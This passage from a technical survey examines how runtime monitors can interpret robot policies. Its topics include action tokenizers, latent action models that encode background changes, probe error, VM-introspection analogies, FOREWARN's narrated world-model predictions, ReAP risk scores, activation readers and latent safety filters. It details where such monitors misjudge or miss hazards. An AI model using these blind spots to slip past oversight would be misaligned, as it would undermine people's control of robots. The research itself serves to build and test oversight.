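Pertsch and colleagues found that π0-FAST matched the original π0 across their tasks with about a fifth of the training computation, but needed roughly 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 for the original. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes early VLAs as using discrete tokens and more recent ones as using diffusion or flow. Its system combines the two by converting the partly refined action into compact codes that the vision-language model can read during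 refinement. A monitor that used those codes would be judging an unfinished action.

### Learned tokenizers in 2026

Much recent work on action tokens replaces the cosine transform with a trained network. An encoder turns an action chunk into a few vectors, and a quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The token is the index of that entry. A decoder turns the entries back into a chunk. Many designs, including *FASTer* (2025), use *residual quantization*, in which each codebook after the first encodes the error left by the previous ones.

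These tokenizers can compress actions heavily. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) compares two that turn eight steps of seven numbers into seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. That is 56 bits for 56 numbers, or one bit per number, whereas binning uses eight bits per number. Such compression inevitably loses some detail, and *M2Tok* (2026) argues that existing discrete tokenizers often lose the fine movements that precise control needs.

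For a monitor, a learned decoder is less convenient than a formula, but still usable. In *ActionPiece* (2026), for instance, the developers freeze the tokenizer before they train the policy, so a monitor could run an identical copy. It could not work out the meaning of an entry by hand, though, and several designs add further complications:

- *Coarse-to-Control* (2026) uses one vocabulary for two purposes. The same token numbers can encode a short movement for immediate execution or a rough plan over a longer period, depending on a separate mode setting. A monitor without the mode could mistake a plan for a command. In execution mode, 42 tokens cover 20 steps, compared with 140 under binning.
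- *SA-VLA* (2026) uses the robot's state to guide the tokenizer. Wherever a decoder takes the state as an input, the monitor needs the same state from the same moment.
- *OAT* (2026) orders its tokens so that the first few already decode to a plausible chunk, and further tokens refine it. A monitor could decode a rough version early, but it would have to check the final version too.

Some designers try to put meaning into the codes themselves. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) trains its first codebook to capture the intention behind an action and the deeper ones to capture the details of control. *Lost in Reconstruction* trains its tokens to align with language. Both methods are meant to make policies easier to train. A monitor might use such a code as a short description of behaviour, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that a code always corresponds to the same kind of behaviour, so someone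 would have to measure that on the robot in question.

It is hard to tell from published work which of these methods run on deployed robots. Research papers from 2026 still commonly use binning and FAST as points of comparison.

### How a latent action model works

All the methods so far need recordings of what the robot's motors did. Such recordings are expensive, while video without them is plentiful. A *latent action model* tries to learn from video alone by inferring a code for what changed between one frame and the next. It has two parts:

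- The inverse model takes a frame o and the next frame o′ and produces a code: z = I(o, o′).
- The forward model takes the first frame and the code and predicts the next frame: ô′ = F(o, z).

Training adjusts both to minimize the reconstruction loss, the average of ‖ô′ − o′‖², which is the squared difference between the predicted and real next frames. The code has much less capacity than a frame, so the inverse model can't pass on the whole frame. The hope is that the action is the most useful thing to put into a small code.

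Developers commonly use the codes as substitute action labels. They run the inverse model over a large collection of video, train a policy to output the code for each frame, and then use a small set of real action labels to train a decoder from codes to motor commands. Or they skip the decoder and continue training the policy on real actions, so the final system no longer uses the codes. A monitor that can read the decoded command should do so. The meaning of the code matters when the monitor acts before decoding, or when the system uses codes to plan.

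In *RepWAM* (2026), a latent action represents a change from one visual state to another and is deliberately independent of any one robot's motors. The same latent action could therefore require different joint movements on two different arms.

### Why the code may record the background

Frames also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as people walking past or the camera shaking. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, using a simplified linear model. The next frame is o′ = o + q + ε, where q is the change that the action causes and ε is all other change. The inverse model is z = Co + Do′ and the forward model is ô′ = Ao + Bz, where training adjusts the matrices A, B, C and D.

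Substituting one into the other gives the prediction error:

ô′ − o′ = (A + BC + BD − I)o + (BD − I)(q + ε)

Zhang and colleagues assume that the changes are uncorrelated with the first frame. Training can then choose A to remove the first term, which leaves the average of ‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖² to minimize. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarizing data with a few numbers, solves this problem by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. The loss contains only the sum q + ε, so nothing in it favours the action over the background.

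For example, suppose the action changes the picture in one direction with variance 1, the background changes it in a perpendicular direction with variance 4, and the code is a single number. If the code records the action, the forward model misses the background change and the loss is 4. The loss is only 1 if the code records the background, so training produces a code for the background. If the action and the background are independent, predicting the action from this code is no better than always guessing the average action.

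The code would record the action if the variances were reversed. If it had two numbers instead of one, it could hold both, and the loss would be zero. But the two would still be mixed together, and nothing in the model would show which part was the action.

Simulations by Zhang and colleagues support this. They used eight-dimensional actions and eight-dimensional outside changes representing other agents. When the outside changes had a variance of 4 and the action's effect a variance of 1, the code captured the outside changes first, and no code size excluded them. When the variance of the outside changes was a quarter that of the action's effect, the code captured the action first. Random noise spread evenly over the picture, such as sensor noise, did little harm at that level.

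They also found a problem with the demonstrations. Suppose a human operator always closes the gripper once it surrounds a cup. The forward model can learn to predict the closing from the first frame, so the code doesn't need to contain it. In the linear analysis, the code captures the part of the action that can't be predicted from the first frame. Skilled, consistent demonstrations can therefore produce codes that omit the most routine actions, which a monitor may still need to identify.

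The same code can also mean different things in different scenes. The linear model has many equally good solutions, and in some the code includes part of the first frame, which the forward model later subtracts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a form of data augmentation prevents this. The developer applies the same random shift to both frames before the inverse model receives them, and uses a different shift for the forward model. The code for "nothing changed" is then the same in every scene.

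### Information from the next frame

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended the linear analysis by separating the robot's state from that of its surroundings. They proved that, if the surroundings vary enough, the best code under the reconstruction loss always depends on the surroundings in the next frame.

The proof works by contradiction. The forward model receives only the first frame and the code, so anything new in the surroundings can reach it only through the code. Suppose the best code contained nothing about the surroundings. The prediction would then have some unavoidable error in the part of the picture that the code can influence. But a different inverse model, which copied that part from the next frame into the code, would remove this error while leaving the rest of the loss unchanged, so the original code could not have been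 the best.

"Enough" here means that the surroundings vary in every direction in which the picture can change. The two-direction example doesn't meet this condition because its background has no effect in the action's direction, so its code could be clean when the action had the larger variance. Real backgrounds are likely to overlap with the robot's movements at least a little. Camera shake, for instance, also moves the picture of the arm.

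Lee and colleagues then tested an existing nonlinear model, LAPA, on recordings of real robots. An earlier project had edited simulated robots into these recordings, which provided pairs of clips showing the same action by robots that looked different. In the swap test, they gave the inverse model the first frame from the original clip and the next frame from the edited one. They then gave the forward model the resulting code and the original first frame. If the code contained only the action, the prediction should have looked like the original next frame.

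The prediction looked more like the swapped frame than the true next frame. Lee and colleagues measured the match in decibels, with higher values meaning a closer match. The prediction matched the true frame 7.3 dB worse than the model's normal prediction for the original clip did, or about 5.4 times the squared error. It matched the swapped frame only 1.9 dB worse than the model's normal prediction for the edited clip did, or about 1.5 times the squared error. The two baselines differ by 1.4 dB, so measured directly, the prediction was about 4 dB closer to the swapped frame than to the true one.

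The test shows that the code can carry the appearance of the next frame and that the forward model uses this information. It provides less evidence about how much this happens in ordinary video, where a robot's appearance doesn't change between frames. The result still matters for a monitor because it shows that two identical actions can have different codes.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to use a few true action labels while the model learns the code. The developer adds a second loss that penalizes the model when a simple function of the code fails to predict the labelled action. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, labelling 1% of the data was enough for the code to capture the action, despite large changes that the action didn't cause.

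Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested this on four simulated bodies that had to run, hop or walk in front of moving videos, with a shaking camera and changing colours. Supervising the latent actions with labels for 2.5% of the data improved the resulting policies 4.2 times on average, to a score of 0.44, where 1 is the score of a policy trained on all the labels. The methods without this supervision used the same labels only afterwards, to train the decoder. The timing mattered because a decoder can't recover an action that the code has left out.

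Labels aren't available for videos of people, so *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) limits the reconstruction loss to pixels that belong to the robot or simulated body. A separate image model marks those pixels, and background movement no longer affects the loss. The method tolerated masks up to three pixels too large or too small, and its error barely changed when up to 75% of the body was hidden during training.

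Masking has a particular disadvantage for safety monitoring. If the mask covers only the arm, training rewards a code that describes how the arm moved but does not directly reward recording that a glass tipped over.

A third approach changes what the forward model predicts. In *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) first gave the model frames with moving backgrounds but asked it to predict the next frame with the background video removed. This restored the codes to the quality obtained from clean video. Real video has no such clean copy, so they used the internal vectors of vision-language models as the target instead. The best instruction told the vision-language model not to describe the background and to focus on the robot arm and the object of the task. On ten simulated arm tasks, success rates rose up to sixfold. They prefer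 this approach to masks because changes in lighting and camera position also alter the arm's own pixels.

The table gives results from two of these papers. The error is the mean squared error in predicting the true action from the code, divided by the variance of the action. An error of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average action.

| Remedy | Source and test data | Error without it | Error with it |
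|---|---|---|---|
| True action labels | Lee and colleagues, real robot recordings | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Pretrained image features (DINOv2) | Same | 0.419 | 0.315 |
| Predicting across two appearances of one action | Same | 0.419 | 0.359 |
| Masked loss | Fechner and colleagues, simulated bodies | 0.511 | 0.206 |
| Masked loss | Same, simulated arm tasks | 0.309 | 0.088 |

In Lee and colleagues' tests, labels gave the largest improvement, and all three of their remedies stopped the predictions from resembling the swapped frame. Their results for DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, seem to conflict with those of Nikulin and colleagues, who found it among the worst prediction targets they tried. However, Lee and colleagues compared DINOv2 with raw pixels on real recordings, whereas Nikulin and colleagues compared it mainly with vision-language models, in scenes with unrelated videos playing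 behind the robot. DINOv2 may well work better than raw pixels but still be poor at separating a robot from other moving things.

### What a probe's error means

The errors in the table come from linear probes. After training the latent action model, the researchers freeze it and use examples with known actions to fit â = Mz + b, which predicts the action â from the code z. The method is simple and makes different codes easy to compare.

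If the probe's error is low, the code contains the action in a form that is easy to extract. The probe can then serve as the missing decoder, and its error indicates how precisely the monitor could read the action. If the hand's movement per step has a standard deviation of 10 mm, an error of 0.120 corresponds to a typical mistake of √0.120 × 10, or about 3.5 mm per step, and an error of 0.419 to about 6.5 mm. The decoder for binned tokens was never wrong by more than 0.08 mm.

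A linear probe's high error doesn't prove that the action is missing, because the code may contain it in a nonlinear form. For example, if a code held the square of a horizontal velocity, and each speed occurred equally often to the left and to the right, a linear probe would detect no relationship between the code and the velocity, even though the code would give the exact speed without the direction.

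A low probe error does not mean that the code contains only the action. In their 2025 experiments, Nikulin and colleagues reduced the probe error by a factor of 2.5 just by enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. The larger code had more room for the action, but also for everything else. Without labels, all their changes together reduced the probe error by a factor of eight but improved the resulting policies by at most a factor of two.

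Probe error is therefore an uncertain guide to how well a code works in practice. Fechner and colleagues found that on simulated bodies, the masked model had a slightly lower error than a model trained with action labels (0.206 against 0.216), but its policies scored much lower (0.378 against 0.566). They suggest that codes trained with labels hold up better when a policy drifts into situations outside its training data. On the arm tasks, a method that first splits the scene into objects had nearly three times the masked model's error but almost the same success rate. However, Nikulin and colleagues reported in 2026 that probe errors on their full datasets predicted success rates well, so the relationship seems to depend on the task and the methods compared.

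An average error can also hide a complete failure in one dimension. If a probe predicted six of the seven numbers perfectly and the gripper not at all, the average error would be 1/7, or 0.14, which looks like a good result. Lee and colleagues saw such failures on real recordings. They report errors only for the hand's change of position, leaving out rotation and the gripper because none of their models, including the one trained with action labels, predicted these better than always guessing the average value would. They attribute this to training from scratch on a small dataset. A monitor that relied on those codes could not detect whether the robot had let go of the glass.

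## Turning decoded actions into a description of behaviour

After decoding, a monitor may have ten target positions for a robot's hand, but to apply a rule about the guest's water, it needs a statement like "the robot puts its fingers inside the cup". It needs an interpreter to turn the positions into that statement. Developers of virtual machine introspection have been building interpreters for raw memory since 2003. Bauman, Ayoade and Lin (2015), in *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring*, examined 64 papers on such tools. In 33 of them, the developers worked out by hand how the virtual machine arranges its data.

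### Interpreting a guest's memory

Jain and colleagues divide most reconstruction into learning and searching. In the learning step, the developer obtains a signature, a description that lets a tool recognize a type of data structure in raw memory. The tool then searches the guest for matches, either by following pointers from a known starting point, as in the process-list example, or by scanning the whole memory, which also finds records that no pointer leads to.

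Experts wrote the earliest signatures. An expert describes the layout of a structure and lists facts that must hold for it, such as that one field has only a few permitted values or that a certain pointer is never null. This is tedious but not technically difficult. The main burden is upkeep, because the expert may have to revise the tool after every kernel release. Coverage is also low, since someone has to identify each structure by hand.

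A program can instead derive the definitions from the kernel's source code. It collects the type definitions and works out which structures can point to which others. The source doesn't always state this, because C allows generic pointers that don't declare what type of data they point to. The tool KOP infers the possible types from how the kernel's code uses each pointer. For a new kernel, the developer reruns the analysis, which requires that kernel's source code.

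Source analysis can go wrong where programmers follow an unwritten convention. Linux keeps some directory records for a while after it has finished with them, and these may contain pointers to memory that the kernel has since reused. The kernel never follows those pointers, but a monitor that did would read one kind of data as another. A later tool, MAS, checks values to reject such pointers.

The third method learns patterns from a clean system. The tool runs a trusted copy of the operating system, performs operations that use the structure being studied, and records which values appear in each field. Some tools also change fields deliberately. If a change crashes the copy, the tool adds a constraint to the signature, since an intruder who violated it would probably crash the guest too. Each new version of the operating system needs another training run, and the patterns fail if the monitored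 guest does something legitimate that never occurred in training.

Developers can avoid most of the interpretation by placing code inside the guest. One design puts a monitoring program inside a randomly chosen running process, and another adds functions to the kernel. Layout changes then rarely matter, but the code still depends on the guest for accurate information, a problem discussed in "When the monitored system can change what its signals mean".

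### Virtuoso and VMST

The fifth method reuses software that already does the interpretation. Every operating system contains code that turns raw memory into a list of processes, and Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues, in *Virtuoso* (2011), extract it automatically:

1. A developer writes a small program that requests the information from the operating system in the ordinary way. Getting the current process's number takes a single call.
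2. Virtuoso runs the program several times on a clean system and records the instructions that execute, including those in the kernel.
3. It works backwards from the output and keeps only the instructions that contributed to it.
4. It merges the recordings and translates them into a program that runs outside the guest and reads the guest's memory.

Virtuoso kept 75,141 of the 302,082 low-level operations in one recording of a Windows process lister. Supporting a new operating system release mostly means running the same small program again. The researchers demonstrated this on Haiku, an obscure operating system whose internals none of them knew.

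Sixteen of the 17 programs the researchers generated for Windows, Linux and Haiku worked correctly on a test memory image. The exception was the program that reads Haiku's clock. Haiku calculates the time from a processor counter, which a memory image doesn't contain. The program gave the right time once the researchers supplied the counter's value. It interpreted the data correctly but lacked an input, like a robot monitor whose camera can't see into a glass.

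A recording also contains only the paths the program took. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues generated two versions of the Windows process lister from different training runs and tried them on three system states. One worked on two states and the other on one. A program merged from both sets of recordings worked on all three, because it could combine the first half of one path with the second half of another.

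Fu and Lin removed the recording step in *Space Traveling across VM* (2012). Their system, VMST, runs a complete trusted copy of the guest's operating system in a second virtual machine. When someone runs the ordinary process-listing program there, VMST redirects the relevant reads of kernel data to the monitored guest's memory, so the program lists the guest's processes. VMST has to select these reads carefully because redirecting reads of the kernel's stack, for instance, would crash the trusted copy.

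Fu and Lin ran 15 standard tools inside and outside a guest and compared their output. Seven tools gave identical output. The other eight differed for harmless timing reasons, such as the process lister including itself when it ran inside the guest. VMST worked unchanged on 14 of 20 Linux kernels. It needed 53 extra lines of code for the six oldest, which find the current process differently.

Reuse has three drawbacks. The trusted copy must match the guest's version, or it will read the wrong parts of memory. Reuse is also slow, although *HYBRID-BRIDGE* (Saberi, Fu and Lin, 2014) made VMST about ten times faster by combining training with redirection. Finally, a reused tool misses whatever the original misses, so VMST's process lister omits any process missing from the list that the ordinary lister reads. To find some of these processes, Fu and Lin wrote a separate program that compares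 the list with the kernel's queue of processes waiting to run.

### Counterparts for learned policies

Some of these methods have close counterparts for policies. Tether's translation of system calls into "copy" and "upload" resembles an expert's signatures, because its developers had to decide in advance which patterns of calls count as each action. A classifier trained on successful and failed robot episodes resembles the patterns learned from a clean system. Placing code in the guest is a little like having the policy explain its own actions, because both depend on the system being monitored.

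The nearest thing to VMST is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. The monitor can run 64 hand positions through the model and examine the predicted effect on a bag of crisps, so nobody has to write rules for that effect. The comparison is loose because VMST executes the same code as the guest, while a world model only approximates the physical world from examples. A world model's output is also usually a vector or a blurry picture, which still has to be described.

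### FOREWARN

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, built an interpreter of this kind, FOREWARN. It predicts the outcomes of several action plans, describes each outcome in words, and selects the plan that best fits the instruction. In one task, a robot had to serve a cup of water to a guest. It was acceptable for the robot to pick up the cup by the handle, but not by the rim with a finger inside.

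The robot was a Franka arm with two cameras. Its policy, a diffusion policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task, produced plans of 64 steps at 15 steps a second, or about 4.3 seconds of movement. For each decision, FOREWARN does the following:

1. It samples 100 plans from the policy and groups them into six typical ones.
2. A world model encodes the current camera images as a *latent state*, a learned vector that stands for the situation. It then predicts the latent states that would follow from each plan and keeps every fourth one, 16 in all.
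3. A small linear layer converts these 16 vectors into a form that a vision-language model can take as input in place of an image.
4. The vision-language model describes each outcome, for example "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
5. The same model reads the six descriptions and the instruction, and chooses a plan.

FOREWARN looks for the plan aᵢ that maximises R(N(f(E(o), aᵢ)), ℓ), where E encodes the observation o, f predicts the latent states, N turns them into a narration, and R scores the narration against the instruction ℓ. The world model can represent several possible futures, but FOREWARN uses only the most likely one. A plan that usually works but occasionally spills the water would therefore be described only as working.

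The data for each task were 250 episodes of the policy, including failures, and the 100 demonstrations. Wu and colleagues held back 50 of these 350 for testing and trained on the rest. The failures matter because a world model trained only on successes would have little basis for predicting a spill. People wrote the narrations, which Wu and colleagues used to tune the vision-language model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, while leaving the world model unchanged.

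### How accurate the narrations were

The researchers compared narrations from five kinds of input to find out which parts of the system mattered. They judged by hand whether each narration matched what the robot did.

| Input to the narrator | Narrator | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image and action numbers | Llama 3.2, tuned | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Predicted future images | GPT-4o, not tuned | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
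| True future images | GPT-4o, not tuned | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Predicted latent states (FOREWARN) | Llama 3.2, tuned | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Latent states from true future images | Llama 3.2, tuned | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The first row is the most direct evidence that decoded numbers are not enough to describe behaviour. The model received the action as text and the current image, and was trained on the same hand-written narrations as FOREWARN, yet it described barely a third of the outcomes correctly. Some other details of its training differed from FOREWARN's, but the gap of 45 percentage points probably comes mainly from the missing prediction.

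The rows for images are harder to interpret. GPT-4o had no training on these tasks, so its results reflect both the lack of tuning and the use of images. The predicted images were also only 64 by 64 pixels. Even so, 0.52 on true images is poor, because the outcome had already happened and the model only had to describe it. In one example with the bag, GPT-4o described a grasp at the edge when the gripper was squeezing the middle.

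Predicting the future gave slightly lower accuracy than observing it (0.82 versus 0.85), but the samples are too small to measure a difference of that size. The paper reports 50 test episodes in one place and 30 in another. With 30 per task, the standard error of an average near 0.82 would be about 0.05.

A separate analysis is less favourable to the world model. On 20 trajectories per task, its predictions were right 78% of the time and the narrations 80%, and Wu and colleagues attribute most of the system's failures to the world model. FOREWARN then classified plans as successes or failures with 83% accuracy. If the steps failed independently and every error made the verdict wrong, the figure would be below 60%. A verdict has only two possible values, so it can be correct even when the description behind it is wrong, but that description would still mislead an operator who relies on it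 to decide what to do next.

### Steering under new instructions

Wu and colleagues then used FOREWARN to choose the robot's actions, first with the instructions from training and then with new ones. In the new cup task, the handle was covered with oil, so the robot should hold the rim. The new bag task required a stable grip instead of a gentle one, so the robot should squeeze the middle. In a third task, moving a fork to a bowl, the new instruction was to use the largest possible contact area, which favoured holding the tines.

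The table gives success rates for the cup, the bag and the fork, in that order.

| Method | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without steering | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 |
| FOREWARN | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Classifier on latent states | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.20 |
| Vision-language model choosing from latent states without narration | 0.80, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 |
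| Narration from action numbers | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 |

The classifier was as good as FOREWARN until the instructions changed. It had learned to separate success from failure under the original instructions and did not take the instruction as an input. With oil on the handle, it kept selecting the handle and failed every time, which is worse than not steering. The test is hard on a fixed classifier because the new instructions largely reversed the right answer. But people do change rules in this way, and a monitor trained on a fixed definition of failure would need new labels each time.

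The fourth row shows that access to a language model was not sufficient. This version received the same latent states and the instruction, but was trained to output the numbers of acceptable plans directly. With new instructions, it did better than the classifier but no better than the unsteered policy on any of the three tasks. Putting the outcome into words first seems to be what allowed the model to apply a new rule.

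Wu and colleagues also ran few trials. They report 20 per result, although every rate is a multiple of 0.1 and the stated error margins fit ten trials better. With 20 trials, an observed success rate of 0.80 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.58 to 0.92. The classifier's drop in performance on the cup is too large to be due to chance, but FOREWARN's advantage over the plain policy on the new fork task (0.60 against 0.30) could be due to chance.

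FOREWARN can also act as a monitor that judges one plan before the robot carries it out. Under new instructions for the cup and the bag, it rejected 27% of acceptable plans and accepted 22% of bad ones. The version that narrated from action numbers was 58% accurate, but only because it classified almost every plan as a failure, including 88% of the acceptable ones.

Such a monitor is useful only where there is enough time to run it. FOREWARN took 3.7 seconds per decision: 0.1 to predict, 1.3 to narrate six plans and 2.3 to choose. That is nearly as long as the movement it judges. It could check a plan before the robot starts, but it is too slow to check each step separately when the robot takes 15 steps a second.

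### Narration with a newer model

GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 date from 2024, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use Gemini 3 Flash, without tuning it on robot data, to narrate video generated by a world model. With these narrations, a version of FOREWARN succeeded in 80% of trials with clear instructions to put a cup in one of two bins, compared with 35% for the policy alone.

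This suggests that a newer model can narrate some predicted images well enough without tuning. But telling the left bin from the right is easier than telling a handle grasp from a rim grasp, and the study assumes that the narrations are correct and complete, so it can't show how much a newer model improves on GPT-4o's 0.35 and 0.52.

The study deals mainly with the next step, in which a model chooses among the narrated outcomes. When the instruction was ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin", the uncalibrated system took a wrong action in 40% of trials. Yuan and colleagues add a "none of the above" option and have the model assign a probability to every option. They then use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases with known answers.

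For each of 80 calibration cases, they find the lowest probability p that the model gave to any correct option at any decision in the task, and score the case as 1 − p. To cover 85% of cases, they take the 69th smallest score, q, because 81 × 0.85 rounds up to 69. In use, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. For example, if q is 0.8 and the model gives the left bin 0.55, the right bin 0.40 and "none" 0.05, the robot keeps both bins and asks the user which one they want. It acts without asking only if a single action remains. If only "none" remains, it asks a person to take over.

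This reduced wrong actions on ambiguous instructions from 40% of trials to 10% and raised successes from 50% to 65%, with 20 trials per condition. The robot correctly asked for help in most of the remaining trials.

The 85% guarantee covers only the choice among narrations, not errors in the world model or the narrator, and it requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. If a wrong narration affected 18% of decisions, roughly the error rate in FOREWARN's test, the guarantee that the narration and the set are both correct would fall to 67%, since the two errors could occur in different cases.

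### Predicting risk without a description

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the outcome of an action chunk, but reduces it to a number. A detector trained on images from successful and failed episodes compresses each observation into a vector and converts that vector into a risk between 0 and 1. A second network uses the current vector and the proposed actions to predict the vector that will follow. The detector scores this predicted vector, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk exceeds its threshold.

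This needs much less human labelling than FOREWARN, because the developers only record whether each episode succeeded. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful episode and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one. These labels are crude because nobody marks when the failure began. If a robot drops a glass at step 180 of a 201-step episode, the target is already 0.5 at step 100, when nothing has gone wrong.

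On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household tasks, combining present and predicted risk worked better than using either alone. The score rewards alarms that are both correct and early, and 1 is perfect. For the robot policy OpenVLA, the score was 0.671 with present risk, 0.683 with predicted risk and 0.701 with both. One competing method separated failures from successes more accurately on this policy (0.808 against 0.770), but its alarms came much later.

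Liu and colleagues use a risk score instead of a narrator, which avoids a narrator's errors but loses its flexibility. The score can stop a robot, but it doesn't show which rule the action would break. It also doesn't take the instruction into account, so a change like the oil on the handle would require new training episodes.

### Language models that read internal vectors

FOREWARN's narrator reads the vectors of a world model. Other researchers have trained language models to answer questions about the internal vectors, or activations, of the system under study. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced one such method. The researchers gave a language model prompts, such as instructions to adopt a persona, recorded its activations, and paired them with questions and answers about the prompts. A second copy of the model then learned to answer the questions from the activations.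 Unlike a probe, which reports one property, this kind of reader accepts any question in ordinary language.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on a wider range of tasks. These readers could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when that information was absent from the text the model was processing. In one test, the information was a secret word that the model had learned to hint at but never output.

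It is difficult to tell whether a reader's answer comes from the activations. Training rewards a plausible answer to every question, and a capable language model can often produce one from general knowledge. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that a method could do well on the datasets used in earlier work without access to the model's activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the reader's own knowledge rather than that of the model being read.

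These studies concern language models. For a robot policy, a reader would make the equivalent error if it reported water in the glass because glasses on dinner tables usually hold water. Testing it on ordinary tables would not reveal the problem, so the test would also need empty glasses, with everything else unchanged.

### What each route requires

The routes differ in how much their developers must know before the monitor runs, and in which step involves guesswork.

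| Route | Needed beforehand | Main guess | Closest introspection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written translation of commands | The action convention and a list of behaviours to recognize | That the list is complete | Expert signatures |
| Risk score, as in ReAP | Successful and failed episodes | That failure still means what it meant in training | Patterns from a clean system |
| General vision-language model on predicted images | A world model | Fine details such as the point of contact | None |
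| Tuned narrator, as in FOREWARN | A world model, failed episodes and hand-written narrations | The outcome, then its description | Reuse of a trusted copy, loosely |
| Reader of activations | Access to the policy's activations and training questions with known answers | Whether the answer comes from the activations | Patterns from a clean system, loosely |

Hand-written translation is the easiest to check, and it works well when a command's effect is documented, as it is for copying a file. It is much less suitable for contact between a gripper and a soft bag, where a monitor needs a learned prediction of the effect. If people are going to change the rules, the monitor also needs a description of the predicted behaviour.

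Errors in learned descriptions are also harder to notice than errors in the output of introspection tools. When an introspection tool prints nonsense after a kernel update, its developer can tell that something is wrong. But when a narrator describes a rim grasp as a handle grasp, the sentence still reads like a correct one.

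## What a latent state leaves out

FOREWARN's narrator reads predicted latent states, so it can describe only what the world model's encoder has kept. If the encoder gives a full glass and an empty glass the same latent state, no amount of further training will help the narrator tell them apart. The same limit applies to any monitor whose only input is the latent state, such as a probe or a risk score.

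Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, put the argument formally. The sensors turn the true situation x into an observation g(x), and the encoder E turns that into a latent state z = E(g(x)). A monitor that reads only z and the proposed action u computes some function r(z, u), so it gives the action the same value in any two situations that share the same z. If the action is safe in one and hazardous in the other, that value must be wrong for one of them.

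Suppose a robot's records contain 100 transitions (each a situation, an action and what followed) that share a latent state and an action. Ninety were safe and ten were hazardous. A monitor that allows the action misses all 10 hazards, and one that refuses it makes 90 needless refusals. A monitor that refuses at random with probability p averages 10(1 − p) misses and 90p needless refusals. With p = 0.8, that is 2 misses and 72 needless refusals. Random refusal reduces misses only by adding needless refusals, an average of nine for every hazard avoided.

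Information can be lost when the system is observed or when the observation is encoded. If two situations produce the same observation, only another sensor or an earlier observation could distinguish them. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) notes that even an "ideal monitor" may misjudge risk because of the mismatch between the system and what the monitor observes. If the observations differ but the encoder merges them, a second encoder that reads the same images could recover the difference.

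### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter combines a monitor of this kind with a way to intervene. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for failures that are easy to recognize in a picture but hard to define in equations, such as spilling a bag of sweets. It works as follows:

1. **Encode.** The encoder turns the camera images and the robot's own position readings into a latent state z.
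2. **Predict.** The latent dynamics, the part of the world model that predicts change, estimate the state z′ that would follow from the proposed action.
3. **Classify.** A safety classifier ℓ(z), trained on images labelled as safe or failed, gives a negative number if z shows a failure and a positive number otherwise.
4. **Look ahead.** A value function V(z) estimates the lowest classifier score the robot would reach from z if it did everything it could to avoid failure.
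5. **Intervene.** If V(z′) is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action that it expects to be safest.

If we ignore random variation, the value function satisfies V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}, where ℓ(z) is the classifier's score for the current state, z′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the available actions. If the classifier gives the current state 0.8 but even the best action leads to a state with value −0.2, then V is −0.2, which means failure is unavoidable even though it hasn't happened yet. In one simulation, a robot pushed two blocks hard enough to topple them. The value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't report a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

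### When the camera shows enough

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle. The filter received the car's heading and an image showing its position. This system is simple enough to solve exactly, so they could identify 250 starting states from which a perfect controller would stay safe. The latent filter's safety policy avoided the obstacle in 240 of the 250 cases, and a policy trained the same way on the true state avoided it in 246.

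The filter judged states about as well as it steered. It wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for the version given the true state. Working from images reduced performance very little here because the observations contained all the information that mattered.

They then trained a world model on biased data, in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. The images still showed the car and the obstacle, but the latent dynamics had never included right turns. This gap made the filter too cautious, but a gap in the recorded failures could make it too permissive. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict.

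On a real robot arm, the researchers used the filter to correct a policy that lifted an open bag of Skittles by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and only one sweet fell in three of those four. The filter failed to prevent spills from classic and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar but that the latent dynamics didn't generalize to how they move.

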